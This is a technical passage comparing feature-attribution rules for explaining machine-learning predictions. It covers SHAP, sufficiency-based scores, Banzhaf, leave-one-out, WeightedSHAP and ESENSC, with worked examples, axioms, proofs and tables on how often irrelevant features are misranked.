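In the sufficiency game, a set of features that nearly guarantees the prediction is worth 0, so the scores can fail to reflect the size of an effect. For the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ from the section on logic, the SHAP scores at (1, 1) were 1.5 and 0.5, in proportion to the coefficients. The sufficiency scores depend on the tolerance, which is the largest change in output that counts as no change.

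| Tolerance | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least 1 but below 3 | 1 | 0 |
| At least 3 but below 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 or more | 0 | 0 |

No tolerance gives scores in a ratio of 3 to 1. With a tolerance of 0, every feature in a linear model with 200 non-zero coefficients would score 1/200, the equal split that linearity was supposed to rule out.

Even Létoffé and colleagues' own illustration is sensitive to this choice. They explain the four-input model with a tolerance of 0.5, so an output of 3/2 counts as the same as 1. Fixing x₂ = 1 is then sufficient too, and both features score 1/2. Their conclusion that only x₁ matters needs a slightly smaller tolerance. (In their 2026 overview, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, they require the two outputs to be equal, which avoids the problem.)

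The scores don't show direction either. In the university example, the rejected woman's gender and department each score 1/2, because fixing both is the only way to guarantee her result. The man with the same application gets in, and he has the same two scores. An auditor would learn that gender played a part in both decisions, but not that it helped him and hurt her. The SHAP scores for the admission decision do show the direction.

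In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), the same researchers, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, try to recover some of the lost detail. They concede that a test for sufficiency doesn't distinguish sets of fixed features that rule out most of the ways to change the prediction from sets that rule out few. Their new game considers each minimal set of features that can be altered to change the prediction. The weight of a minimal set is the number of altered inputs that change the prediction by changing just those features. Fixing any feature in the set rules out all of those inputs. The value of a set of fixed features is the total weight of the minimal sets it rules out, divided by the number of all minimal sets.

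Their example has three features, and any two of them guarantee the prediction, so each scores 1/3 in the sufficiency game. Changing features 1 and 2 together can alter the prediction in one way, changing 1 and 3 in four ways, and changing 2 and 3 in two. The Shapley value divides each weight equally between the two features involved, which breaks the tie and gives feature 1 a score of 0.83, feature 2 a score of 0.50 and feature 3 a score of 1. But the counts depend on how many values each feature can take, so recording a feature in finer steps can raise its score. Perhaps for this reason, Huang and colleagues use ratios instead of counts in their program. The new scores are still never negative, so they don't show the direction of a feature's effect.

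### Impossible inputs and the cost of checking

Sufficiency requires the prediction to hold for every input that matches the fixed features, including inputs that could never occur. Suppose a lender's model approves people who are retired and at least 21, and we want to explain why it approved a retired 70-year-old. Nobody in the population is retired and under 21, so among real people, being retired is enough for approval. But the model would refuse a retired 20-year-old, so the only sufficient set is {retired, age}, and each feature scores 1/2.

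Interventional SHAP also uses these impossible people, but it weights them by how common each value is on its own. If 30 percent of the population is retired and 10 percent is under 21, age scores 0.05 and being retired scores 0.65. A single impossible exception has little effect on an average, but it is enough to break a guarantee. We could exclude impossible inputs by checking only real records, but that would also exclude many possible inputs, so sets would look sufficient when they are not.

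The exact scores are also harder to compute than SHAP scores for some models. For deterministic and decomposable circuits, a class of logical circuits, known algorithms compute exact SHAP scores in time polynomial in the circuit's size. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the sufficiency scores for the same circuits is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. The difficulty comes from the second requirement. Because a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, a fast algorithm for the scores would also quickly decide which features are relevant, and that problem is NP-complete for these circuits. Létoffé and colleagues' 2026 overview lists exact computation as an open research topic. Huang and colleagues' weighted version is easier for decision trees, where they can compute it in polynomial time.

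## Changing the axioms

We can also keep the average-output game and change what we require of the scores. Sarpong and Commey describe choosing an attribution method as choosing which axioms to keep. Researchers have proposed dropping efficiency, linearity or symmetry, and some justify their replacements much better than others.

### What each set of axioms allows

Linearity and the dummy axiom already determine the general form of the scores. Suppose a feature makes the same marginal contributions in two games. If we subtract one game from the other, the feature contributes nothing to the result and scores 0 there. By linearity, it must then have the same score in both games. Its score therefore depends only on its marginal contributions, and linearity makes it a weighted sum of them:

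φᵢ(v) = Σ pᵢ(S) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over all sets S that do not contain i.

So far the weights pᵢ(S) can be any numbers, but two mild conditions are usually added. If a feature adds the same amount c to every set, it should score c, so its weights must add up to 1. If a feature never lowers the value of a set, its score should not be negative, so no weight can be negative. The rules that remain are weighted averages of marginal contributions. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and other works call them probabilistic values.

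Robert Weber proved in 1988 that if we add efficiency, the rule has to average over orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does, but some orders may count more than others. If we add symmetry instead, the weight of a set can depend only on how many features it contains, and the rule is called a semivalue.

The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. Let wₖ be the total weight a semivalue gives to a feature's contributions when the feature is the kth to join. In a game with n features where a set is worth 1 if it has at least k features and 0 otherwise, a feature contributes 1 when it joins kth and 0 otherwise, so it scores wₖ. Efficiency requires the n equal scores to add up to 1, so wₖ is 1/n for every k. Efficiency is therefore the reason the Shapley value gives all set sizes equal weight.

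Li and colleagues give a formula for semivalues with a simple interpretation. We include each of the other features with probability t and average our feature's contribution to the resulting sets. If t is 1, all the others are always present, and the result is leave-one-out. If t is 1/2, every set is equally likely, and the result is the Banzhaf value. Drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value.

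### Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value

Leave-one-out needs only n + 1 set values, and its scores are easy to interpret. But it gives 0 to both features when either can replace the other, as in "1 OR 1". The Banzhaf value avoids this by using the values of all sets.

The Banzhaf value weights every set of other features equally, whereas the Shapley value weights every set size equally. Most sets are of middling size, so with 100 features, sets of 40 to 59 other features get more than 95 percent of the Banzhaf weight but 20 percent of the Shapley weight. With many features, the Banzhaf value therefore measures what a feature adds when we know about half of the others. It is hard to think of a user who wants to know that in particular.

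A better argument for the Banzhaf value uses a different axiom. If we merge two features into one player, the merged player's score should be the sum of the two separate scores. Among semivalues, only the Banzhaf value satisfies this in every game. To see why, let S be a set that contains neither i nor j. The value of S ∪ {i} is added to i's score with the weight of S and subtracted from j's score with the weight of S ∪ {i}. The merged game has no set with i but not j, so this value must cancel out of the sum, and the two weights must be equal. Sets of every size therefore have the same weight, as in the Banzhaf value.

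This is a sensible requirement for features, because it is often arbitrary whether a dataset stores something in one column or two. But it covers only two features at a time. In the earlier example of an exact copy, A and B were worth 4 each alone and 6 together. The table shows what happens as we add copies of B.

| Columns holding B's information | Shapley: A | Shapley: those columns together | Banzhaf: A | Banzhaf: those columns together | Leave-one-out: A | Leave-one-out: those columns together |
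|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.00 | 0.11 | 2 | 0 |

With two columns, the Banzhaf value keeps B's total at 3, as the merging axiom requires. With nine, the total falls almost to zero, because a copy contributes only when the other eight are all absent, which is true of few sets. If B were a sensitive feature, a company could hide its influence by adding columns. The Shapley value also changes, but efficiency prevents the columns' combined credit from vanishing. Critics of efficiency rarely discuss this argument for it.

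### Learning the weights

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, also drop efficiency, but they choose the weights on set sizes from the data. They want to rank features, and they point out that multiplying every Shapley value by the same positive constant violates efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. This shows that a ranking doesn't need efficiency, but not that it should differ from SHAP's, so they need a separate argument against weighting all set sizes equally.

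They argue that contributions to some sizes of set may be more informative than others. To judge a ranking, they reveal the features one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest absolute score. After each step they record the distance between the prediction and the average output given the features revealed so far. They call the sum of these distances the AUP (area under the prediction recovery error curve), and a lower AUP is better.

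One of their models is f = 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. For the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5.

| | Average output if we know only this feature | Distance from the prediction | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| x₂ | −3.8 | 3.3 | −3.2 | −2.6 |

The Shapley value ranks x₂ first, but revealing x₁ first gives the lower AUP. Kwon and Zou found a sizeable region of instances where this happens in all four combinations of model and correlation they tried, and the region grew with the correlation.

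The Shapley ranking is not obviously wrong here. Knowing only x₁ suggests a positive output, while knowing only x₂ gives the right sign but overshoots. AUP also favors leave-one-out by construction when there are only two features. Once one feature is revealed, the remaining distance to the full prediction equals the size of the other's leave-one-out score, so ranking by leave-one-out always gives the lowest AUP.

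With 100 equally correlated features and a linear model, leave-one-out again beat the Shapley value, but it was also the hardest to estimate accurately. Kwon and Zou therefore look for a compromise. WeightedSHAP tries a list of weightings and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the user chooses. In their experiments they used 13 weightings, including leave-one-out and the Shapley value, and the measure was AUP. These are the results for a correlation of 0.6.

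| Rule | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

WeightedSHAP recovered the predictions of gradient boosting models faster than the Shapley value on all eight datasets tested, four for regression and four for classification. This is weak evidence, because WeightedSHAP picks its weights by AUP from a list that includes the Shapley weights, so its AUP can't be worse than the Shapley value's.

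Their tests against the true outcomes are more independent. On the airfoil dataset, the model had a mean squared error of 0.53 when it was given the 10 features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest. The error was never that low with the Shapley ranking, whatever the number of features. Both rankings end with the full set of features, so the model must have been more accurate with some features hidden. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley ranking never reached that AUC. They also show images of handwritten digits where WeightedSHAP highlights the last stroke of a nine and SHAP misses it, but they selected images on which the two methods differed a lot.

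Choosing the weights adds little computing time. On the fraud data, estimating the marginal contributions took 20.7 seconds per instance and choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds.

WeightedSHAP gives up linearity as well as efficiency. Each weighting it considers gives a semivalue, which is linear, but the whole procedure isn't linear because it can select different weights for different models. It can also violate the consistency property that Lundberg and Lee valued. Suppose a feature contributes 4 when it comes first and 2 when it comes last, and after retraining it contributes 5 and 3. If WeightedSHAP puts all the weight on coming first for the old model and on coming last for the new one, the feature's score falls from 4 to 3 even though it contributes more in every context.

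Kwon and Zou don't propose a replacement axiom. They say there is no agreed way to measure the quality of an attribution, and users should choose a measure that suits their task. This is more honest than presenting one set of axioms as right for everyone. But users who can state a measure don't have to use semivalues, since they could search directly for the ranking that scores best on that measure.

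### A faster rule with its own theorem

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, keep efficiency and the dummy axiom and give up linearity, mainly to save computation. Their rule uses only two of a feature's marginal contributions, the one it makes when it comes first and the one it makes when it comes last. It averages the two, and then divides whatever is left of the total equally:

ψⱼ = ½ [ v({j}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(N) − v(N ∖ {j}) ] + R/m.

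Here R is the total minus the sum of all the averages. A feature is active if at least one of its two contributions isn't zero, and m is the number of active features. Inactive features score 0. The rule needs the values of only 2n + 2 sets, which is 62 for thirty features.

The honors student from the section on logic, whose scores have to add up to −0.417, makes a convenient example.

| Feature | Contribution if first | Contribution if last | Average | Score |
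|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors status | −0.417 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Urban household | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Sciences | −0.917 | 0 | −0.458 | −0.5 |

The averages add up to −0.292, which leaves −0.125 to divide equally, or −0.042 for each feature. The final scores equal the SHAP scores, including the 0 for the feature that guarantees the prediction. Hiraki and colleagues prove that the two rules agree whenever the game has no interactions among three or more features, so they agree for every model with two features.

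Dividing the remainder equally among the active features corrects their averages to the right total with the smallest sum of squared changes. Hiraki and colleagues also tried dividing the total in proportion to the contributions, which works badly when some are negative. If two features contribute 10 and −9 alone and 15 together, their separate contributions sum to 1, so the proportional rule multiplies both by 15 and gives them 150 and −135.

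Their theorem uses five axioms:

- Efficiency, as in Shapley's theorem.
- Null player: this is the dummy axiom.
- Restricted differential marginality: if the difference between what two features add to each set is the same in two games, the difference between their scores must be the same too. This applies only if both features are active and the two games have the same active features.
- Pairwise interaction splitting: if a game has only individual effects and interactions between pairs, each feature gets its own effect plus half of every interaction it takes part in.
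- Information parsimony: the scores may depend on the values of at most 2n + 2 sets.

For games with four or more features, at least one of them active, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. SHAP satisfies the first four but violates information parsimony, because its scores depend on the value of every set of features.

The case for these axioms is weaker than the case for Shapley's. Pairwise interaction splitting requires the Shapley value for a class of games, so anyone who objects to dividing interactions equally has no reason to accept it. Restricted differential marginality weakens a condition that SHAP satisfies in full, and the full condition, together with efficiency and the null player axiom, gives the Shapley value.

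Information parsimony limits how much computation an explanation can take. A loan applicant has no reason to care how many sets the lender evaluated, except that she is more likely to receive an explanation that takes less computation. Hiraki and colleagues justify the limit by starting from three features, which have 8 sets, and allowing two more sets for each extra feature, for a total of 2n + 2 sets with n features. They also prove that the first four axioms already make 2n + 2 particular sets matter, so the limit leaves no room for any others. A slightly higher limit might therefore allow other rules.

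A rule that uses only those sets can't tell a feature that contributes nothing when it comes first or last from one that never contributes at all. The null player axiom then forces both to score 0, even if the former matters a great deal in sets of intermediate size. Hiraki and colleagues say that this stronger condition "is not imposed for normative reasons". It can also leave ESENSC undefined. If any two or more of four features are worth 1 together and a single feature is worth 0, each feature contributes 0 when it comes first and 0 when it comes last. All four would then have to score 0, but their scores must add up to 1. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/4.

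Under ESENSC, a feature that never lowers the output can also get a negative score, which violates Young's monotonicity condition. In one of their examples, three of the four features are worth 1 together, with or without the fourth. Every other set is worth 0.1 if it contains the fourth feature and 0 if it doesn't. The fourth feature scores −0.05 under ESENSC and 0.075 under the Shapley value.

Hiraki and colleagues measured how close ESENSC scores came to exact SHAP scores, in size and in ranking. On California house prices and a credit dataset, ESENSC was close to SHAP, and usually closer than the common approximations, including KernelSHAP. Its computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features, up to 512. They could compute exact SHAP only for up to 16 features, and in the housing data all but eight features were random noise, which makes strong interactions among many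 features less likely. One version of TreeSHAP in the comparison uses conditional averages, so part of its distance from interventional SHAP comes from using a different game, not from estimation error.

These results support ESENSC as a fast approximation of SHAP. Someone who thinks SHAP's scores measure the wrong thing has little reason to prefer ESENSC, because it is designed to reproduce those scores.

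### Fitting the game with an additive function

Li and colleagues give up both linearity and efficiency. They treat the scores as an attempt to summarize the game. We guess the value of each set as a constant b plus the scores x of its members, and choose b and the scores to make the guesses as accurate as possible:

minimize Σ | b + Σ xᵢ − v(S) |ᵖ, where the first sum is over all sets S and the second is over the features in S.

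With p = 2 this is ordinary least squares, and the scores are the Banzhaf values. With any other p above 1, the rule isn't linear when there are more than two features. A larger p puts more emphasis on the sets with the worst guesses, and p = ∞ minimizes the single largest error. For example, in a game where three features are worth 1 together and any smaller set is worth 0, each feature scores 0.25 with p = 2 and 0.33 with p = ∞, because the set of all three then has more influence. If several choices of scores do equally well, the rule takes the one with the smallest sum of squares.

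Li and colleagues prove that the scores satisfy four conditions for every p above 1. A feature that always adds c scores c, and including it in the game doesn't change the other scores. Interchangeable features get equal scores. A feature that never lowers the value of a set can't score below 0, and one that never raises it can't score above 0. Adding a constant to the value of every set doesn't change the scores. When p = 1, the first condition fails because there can be many equally good solutions.

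The four conditions are easy to accept, but they don't determine p, so Li and colleagues have no uniqueness theorem to replace Shapley's. Their case rests on approximation, which gives the scores a clear meaning as the additive function closest to the game but doesn't determine how to measure closeness.

Another rule, the egalitarian least core, gives up only linearity. It divides the full total among the features so that the largest shortfall of any set is as small as possible, where a set's shortfall is its value minus the sum of its members' scores. If several divisions tie, the rule uses the one with the smallest sum of squared scores.

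Li and colleagues compared the rules by ranking features on 12 datasets, using small models of five boosted trees and 100 instances per dataset. They scored the rankings by inclusion AUC, which is high when the features that raise the output come first. The six nonlinear rules were the egalitarian least core and one rule for each of five values of p. The eleven linear rules were the Banzhaf value and ten Beta Shapley values, a family of semivalues that includes the Shapley value and others that favor smaller or larger sets.

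| Dataset | Best nonlinear rule | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| letter | 2.59 | 1.85 |
| jannis | 27.27 | 24.53 |
| FOTP | 33.68 | 31.52 |
| GPSP | 10.82 | 10.32 |
| wave_energy | 18.09 | 17.77 |
| spambase | 26.74 | 26.83 |

The best nonlinear rule beat the best linear rule on ten of the twelve datasets. The four largest gains are at the top of the table, and the other six were below 2 percent. Picking the best rule after seeing the results makes both kinds look better than they would for a user, who has to choose beforehand. With p fixed at 5, the nonlinear rule still beat all eleven linear rules on eight datasets. The Banzhaf value also beat all ten Beta Shapley values on eight, which is some evidence that requiring efficiency reduces accuracy on this measure.

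Inclusion AUC tests only one use of the scores, so these gains don't show whether the scores would help an applicant or an auditor. Nonlinear rules also lose a computational advantage. Fast algorithms compute semivalues exactly for tree models, partly because linearity lets them work on one tree at a time. For models with more than 30 features, Li and colleagues had to fit the nonlinear scores to a sample of 1,000 sets per feature.

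With two features, the choice of p makes no difference. There are four set values and three numbers to fit, and the best fit always spreads the error evenly over the four sets. The scores then equal the Shapley values, so the rejected woman in the university example still gets 0 for gender.

### Giving some features priority

Without symmetry, an analyst can treat some features as coming before others, as in Frye's proposal to put causes before their effects. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages contributions only over the orders that respect a graph of such relations, and adds a weight for each feature that makes it tend to come earlier or later when the graph leaves the order open. The scores still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom. Under a further axiom, a unanimity game on a set that includes all its members' predecessors gives credit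 only to members that precede no other member. If age precedes occupation, for example, all of an interaction between them goes to occupation. This is reasonable if the analyst wants to credit only what occupation adds once age is known, but an auditor worried about age discrimination would want the opposite. The remaining axioms mostly serve to select a formula, by assuming a particular product form for the probability of each order and requiring it to agree with two older rules in special cases.

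Setting the priorities requires outside knowledge, and the scores can be sensitive to them. Lee and colleagues used 12 features from census data to explain a model's average predicted probability of the correct income class. They replaced a simple graph, in which four demographic features came first, with a more detailed one that included some relations suggested by an AI system, and the scores changed noticeably. Adding or removing a single relation usually shifted the scores by less than 5 percent, but a few relations mattered much more. When Lee and colleagues varied the weights, the scores for native country and family relationship were the least stable, while those for marital status and capital losses hardly changed. They recommend such tests to find the relations that need careful checking. This is good advice because an analyst who can choose the order can influence which features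 get the credit.

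## Whether the axioms or the game cause the misranking

Critics of SHAP disagree about what causes the misranking. Létoffé and colleagues keep all four axioms and write that SHAP's shortcomings "can be solely attributed" to the value functions that earlier researchers chose. Critics who propose new axioms keep the average-output game and blame the way the Shapley value reduces it to one score per feature. The honors student's tree is small enough that we can test both views by hand, changing the game and the rule one at a time.

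### One student, three games and three rules

The tree predicts 1 activity for every honors student, and our student's SHAP scores are 0 for honors status, 0.083 for her urban household and −0.5 for studying sciences. The table gives the value of every set of her features in three games.

| Features known | Average prediction | Share of students predicted 1 | Prediction guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
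| None | 17/12 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Honors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Urban | 5/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sciences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Honors, urban | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honors, sciences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Urban, sciences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average-prediction column shows SHAP's game, and the last column shows the sufficiency game. The middle column shows a milder game that Létoffé and colleagues tried, the class-indicator game, which replaces the number of activities with 1 if the prediction is 1 and 0 otherwise. Six of the twelve combinations are honors students, who all get a prediction of 1, and nobody else does. The value is therefore 1/2 until we know she is an honors student, and 1 afterwards.

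Applying three rules to each game gives these scores.

| Game | Rule | Honors | Urban | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | Shapley | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 |
| | Banzhaf | −0.021 | 0.063 | −0.521 |
| | Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Class indicator | All three rules | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | All three rules | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf value averages each feature's four marginal contributions with equal weight. The four contributions of honors status from the earlier table add up to −1/12, so its value is about −0.021. The urban household contributes 1/4 when added first and nothing otherwise, so it gets 1/16. Sciences contributes −11/12 when added first, −7/6 after the urban household, and nothing once we know her honors status, so it gets −25/48. Leave-one-out uses only the contribution a feature makes when added last. Removing honors status lowers the average from 1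 to 1/2, and removing either of the other features leaves it at 1.

The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out both give up efficiency and keep the other three axioms, but only one of them removes the misranking, so giving up efficiency isn't enough by itself. The ranking depends on how much weight a rule puts on sets that already contain most of the features. Suppose we include each of the other features with probability t and average a feature's contributions over the resulting sets, as in the earlier description of semivalues. Honors status then gets the largest score only if t is above about 0.77. The Banzhaf value corresponds to t = 1/2 and leave-one-out to t = 1.

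Either a different game or a different rule can fix the misranking for this tree. Changing the game is the more robust fix, because in the class-indicator game honors status adds 1/2 to every set and the other features add nothing. Every weighted average of contributions therefore gives the same correct attributions.

### What averaging the labels does

The earlier formula for the score of honors status was 1/2 − (a + 2b)/36, where a and b are the predictions for non-urban and urban arts students outside the honors program. Urban household has a score of (b − a)/36, and sciences has a score of −(a + 2b)/36.

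If neither label is negative, honors status has the largest score only when a + 2b is less than 9. The tree's labels are 4 and 7, so a + 2b is 18. The class-indicator game amounts to replacing both labels with 0, and the formulas then give 0.5, 0 and 0.

The average is meaningful if the labels count activities, but not if they are codes for types of club, because 4 and 7 would then be arbitrary. If they do count activities, a defender can say that SHAP explains how many activities she is predicted to take up. The tree shows a fault only if the user wanted to know why the prediction is 1 and not something else.

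The cancellation also requires a prediction that lies between the model's other outputs. Our student's 1 lies between 0 and 7, so learning her honors status raises the average in some contexts and lowers it in others. This can't happen when the only outputs are 0 and 1. Suppose such a model outputs 1 and one feature guarantees that output by itself. Every set containing the feature then has the maximum value of 1. Adding the feature never lowers a set's value, and adding it first raises the value, so its score is positive. No other feature can score higher, because replacing the decisive feature with another can never raise a set's value. If the output is 0, the same argument holds with the signs reversed. The class-indicator game always has this form, so it can never give 0 to a feature that decides the prediction alone.

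A model can have outputs on both sides of the prediction without using class labels. The four-input model from the section on logic is a regression model with outputs of −1/2, 1 and 3/2, and its decisive feature x₁ also scored 0. If we instead explain whether the output is exactly 1, x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. Averaging causes the misranking in this model, since its outputs are not numbers assigned to classes.

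### A model with nothing to relabel

The misranking is harder to blame on the labels in the silent alarm example, because the alarm's output is already yes or no. The alarm rings only if it is on and exactly one of three windows is open, so the three closed windows guarantee silence. *Explainability is NOT a Game* contains the full calculation for a decision tree that computes the same function. We can shorten the calculation, because the alarm's contribution depends only on how many closed windows we already know about.

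| Closed windows known | Chance of ringing, switch unknown | Chance of ringing, switched on | Contribution of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value weights the four rows equally, so the irrelevant switch scores 11/64, or 0.17. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to −3/16, which leaves −0.12 for each window. The Banzhaf value weights the rows 1, 3, 3 and 1, because there are three ways to know about one window and three ways to know about two. The switch then gets 0.21 and each window −0.07, so the misranking is worse. Leave-one-out gives the switch 0 and each window −1/2.

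This example helps assess the critics' own reasons for the failures. *Explainability is NOT a Game* suggests that game theory accepts every coalition of players, but that some sets of features should not count toward an explanation. Later work by the same researchers adds that the numbers assigned to the classes enter the average.

The suggestion about sets doesn't specify which ones to exclude. On one natural reading, we would count only the steps that turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one. This works for the alarm. The switch never completes a sufficient set, so it scores 0, and each window scores −0.15. But all three of the student's features would also score 0. Her urban household and her field of study should, but every step in which we learn her honors status completes a sufficient set, so all four of its contributions still count and still cancel. We therefore need both reasons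 to explain the two errors. The student's honors status scores 0 because of the class numbers, and the alarm's switch gets credit because of sets that leave the prediction open.

### Leave-one-out and irrelevant features

Leave-one-out gave 0 to the irrelevant features in both examples, and we can prove that it always does. Take all the features together. They guarantee the prediction, so we can remove features one at a time until we reach a minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set, so this one must lie entirely among the other features. The other features are then sufficient too, because adding features to a sufficient set never undoes the guarantee. Every input that agrees with the instance on them gets the same prediction, and so does their average. Removing the irrelevant feature changes nothing, and its score is 0. (If we count outputs within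 a tolerance δ as the same, the score can be at most δ in size.)

The converse is false, because leave-one-out can also give 0 to a relevant feature. The earlier "1 OR 1" example, "x₁ or x₂" at (1, 1), shows this. Either feature guarantees the output by itself, so both are relevant, but leave-one-out gives 0 to both. SHAP does better here and gives each 1/8.

In general, leave-one-out can give a non-zero score only to a feature that belongs to every minimal sufficient set, which Huang and Marques-Silva call a necessary feature. One of their Boolean functions shows how much this leaves out. It can describe an application that normally needs approval from two reviewers, but on the fast track only the assigned reviewer's vote counts. The four features are the two votes, the track and the assigned reviewer. In the case to be explained, both reviewers voted no, the application was on the fast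 track with reviewer 2 assigned, and it failed.

Two minimal sets guarantee this result. One consists of the two negative votes, and the other of reviewer 2's assignment and vote. The fast track is in neither set, so it is irrelevant.

| Feature | SHAP score | Leave-one-out | Shapley value in the sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 voted no | −0.125 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Reviewer 2 voted no | −0.333 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
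| On the fast track | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 2 assigned | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

SHAP gives credit to the fast track and none to the assignment. Leave-one-out finds the vote that would have changed the result by itself but misses two relevant features.

Such misses are unsurprising because leave-one-out takes little compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) is mainly about how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer. It extends the earlier point about how much compute sufficiency scores take to any measure that gives 0 to every irrelevant feature and to no others, whatever axioms the measure satisfies.

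### What would show the axioms to be at fault

The axioms permit the critics' preferred scores, but this is a weaker defence than it sounds because the axioms permit any scores. Given any list of numbers, one per feature, we can define a game in which the value of a set of features is the sum of its members' numbers. The Shapley values of that game are the original numbers. Someone who is free to choose the game can therefore get any scores without breaking an axiom, so a bad explanation alone cannot refute the axioms.

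Anyone arguing against the axioms must first justify their choice of game without appealing to the scores it produces. They must then show that, in that game, every rule satisfying the axioms gives unacceptable answers and some other rule does not.

For yes-or-no models, we can make such an argument if we fix the average-output game and accept the critics' standard that a feature should score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The rules that satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom and the two mild conditions from the previous section are those that score a feature by a weighted average of its marginal contributions. In the alarm example, the switch makes a positive contribution to every set except the one that contains all the windows, so it can score 0 only if the rule puts all the weight on that set. This holds for any number of windows, and any feature could be the switch, so the rule has to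 be leave-one-out. But leave-one-out gives 0 to both relevant features in "x₁ or x₂", so no rule of this kind meets the standard.

This argument doesn't use efficiency or symmetry, so giving them up wouldn't help, but giving up linearity would. If a yes-or-no model outputs 1 and every combination of feature values can occur, the average output with a set of features fixed is 1 exactly when the set is sufficient. We can therefore replace every average below 1 with 0, take the Shapley value of the resulting game, and multiply it by the difference between the prediction and the overall average output. As a rule for the average-output game, this satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not linearity, and it gives 0 to exactly the irrelevant features. It is a rescaled version of the sufficiency score that Létoffé and colleagues recommend. They describe the score as a new game with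 the old axioms, but for these models we could equally well describe it as the old game without linearity.

With more than two possible outputs, the two descriptions are no longer equivalent, and the game is clearly at fault by this standard. Suppose x₁ is 0 or 1, x₂ is 0, 1 or 2, and all six combinations are equally likely. One model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₁x₂, so both output 1 at (1, 1).

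| Features known | Average of x₁ | Average of x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two models have the same average-output game, but x₂ is irrelevant in the first model and relevant in the second. No rule that uses only this game, linear or not, can distinguish them. Anyone who accepts relevance as the standard therefore has to change the game, as Létoffé and colleagues say. Neither of these arguments gives people who reject that standard a reason to abandon the game or the axioms.

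The earlier argument about linearity was that adding certain games to another leaves its Shapley values unchanged. This doesn't settle whether the axioms or the game cause the misranking, but it applies to every game, including the critics' own. Suppose one lender requires both a steady income and a guarantor, another accepts either, and an applicant has both. The two sufficiency games differ by a game of this kind, and income and guarantor score 1/2 each with both lenders. If her guarantor withdrew, the applicant would lose the first loan and keep the second, but she can't tell from her scores which loan depends on the guarantor. Leave-one-out in the same games gives each feature 1 with the first lender and 0 with the second.

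But symmetry and efficiency produce these scores without linearity, since they require two interchangeable features that share a total of 1 to get half each. The features aren't misranked either, because both are relevant to both decisions and they tie. The invisible games show that the scores discard information about the game. To count this against the axioms, a critic also has to show that the applicant needed the discarded information and couldn't have got it by asking for the Shapley value of some other game.

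## How often misranking happens

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé have also counted how often SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, first in abstract functions and then in models built from data. The high percentages they report depend heavily on what they count and which inputs they include.

### Every function of four features

A function with four yes-or-no features has 16 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions with a yes-or-no output. For each one, Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact SHAP scores at all 16 inputs, treating every input as equally likely, and compared the scores with relevance.

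| Issue | Functions with at least one case | Share of all functions |
|---|---|---|
| I1: an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| I2: an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| I3: a relevant feature scores 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| I4: I1 and I3 occur together | 2,592 | 3.96% |

In a later count, the same researchers found I5, where an irrelevant feature has the largest score, in 1.9 percent of functions. They found I6, where a relevant and an irrelevant feature have scores with the same sign, in more than 55 percent. No function showed I8, the complete reversal seen in the honors student's tree.

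This table counts a function if the issue occurs for at least one of its 16 inputs. Misranking (I2) is much less common when counted by prediction, occurring in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 predictions, or 10 percent. An affected function misranks features at 2.6 of its 16 inputs on average. Misranking is possible only when a prediction has both relevant and irrelevant features. By the definition of relevance, 585,472 of the predictions do, and SHAP misranks features in 18 percent of those.

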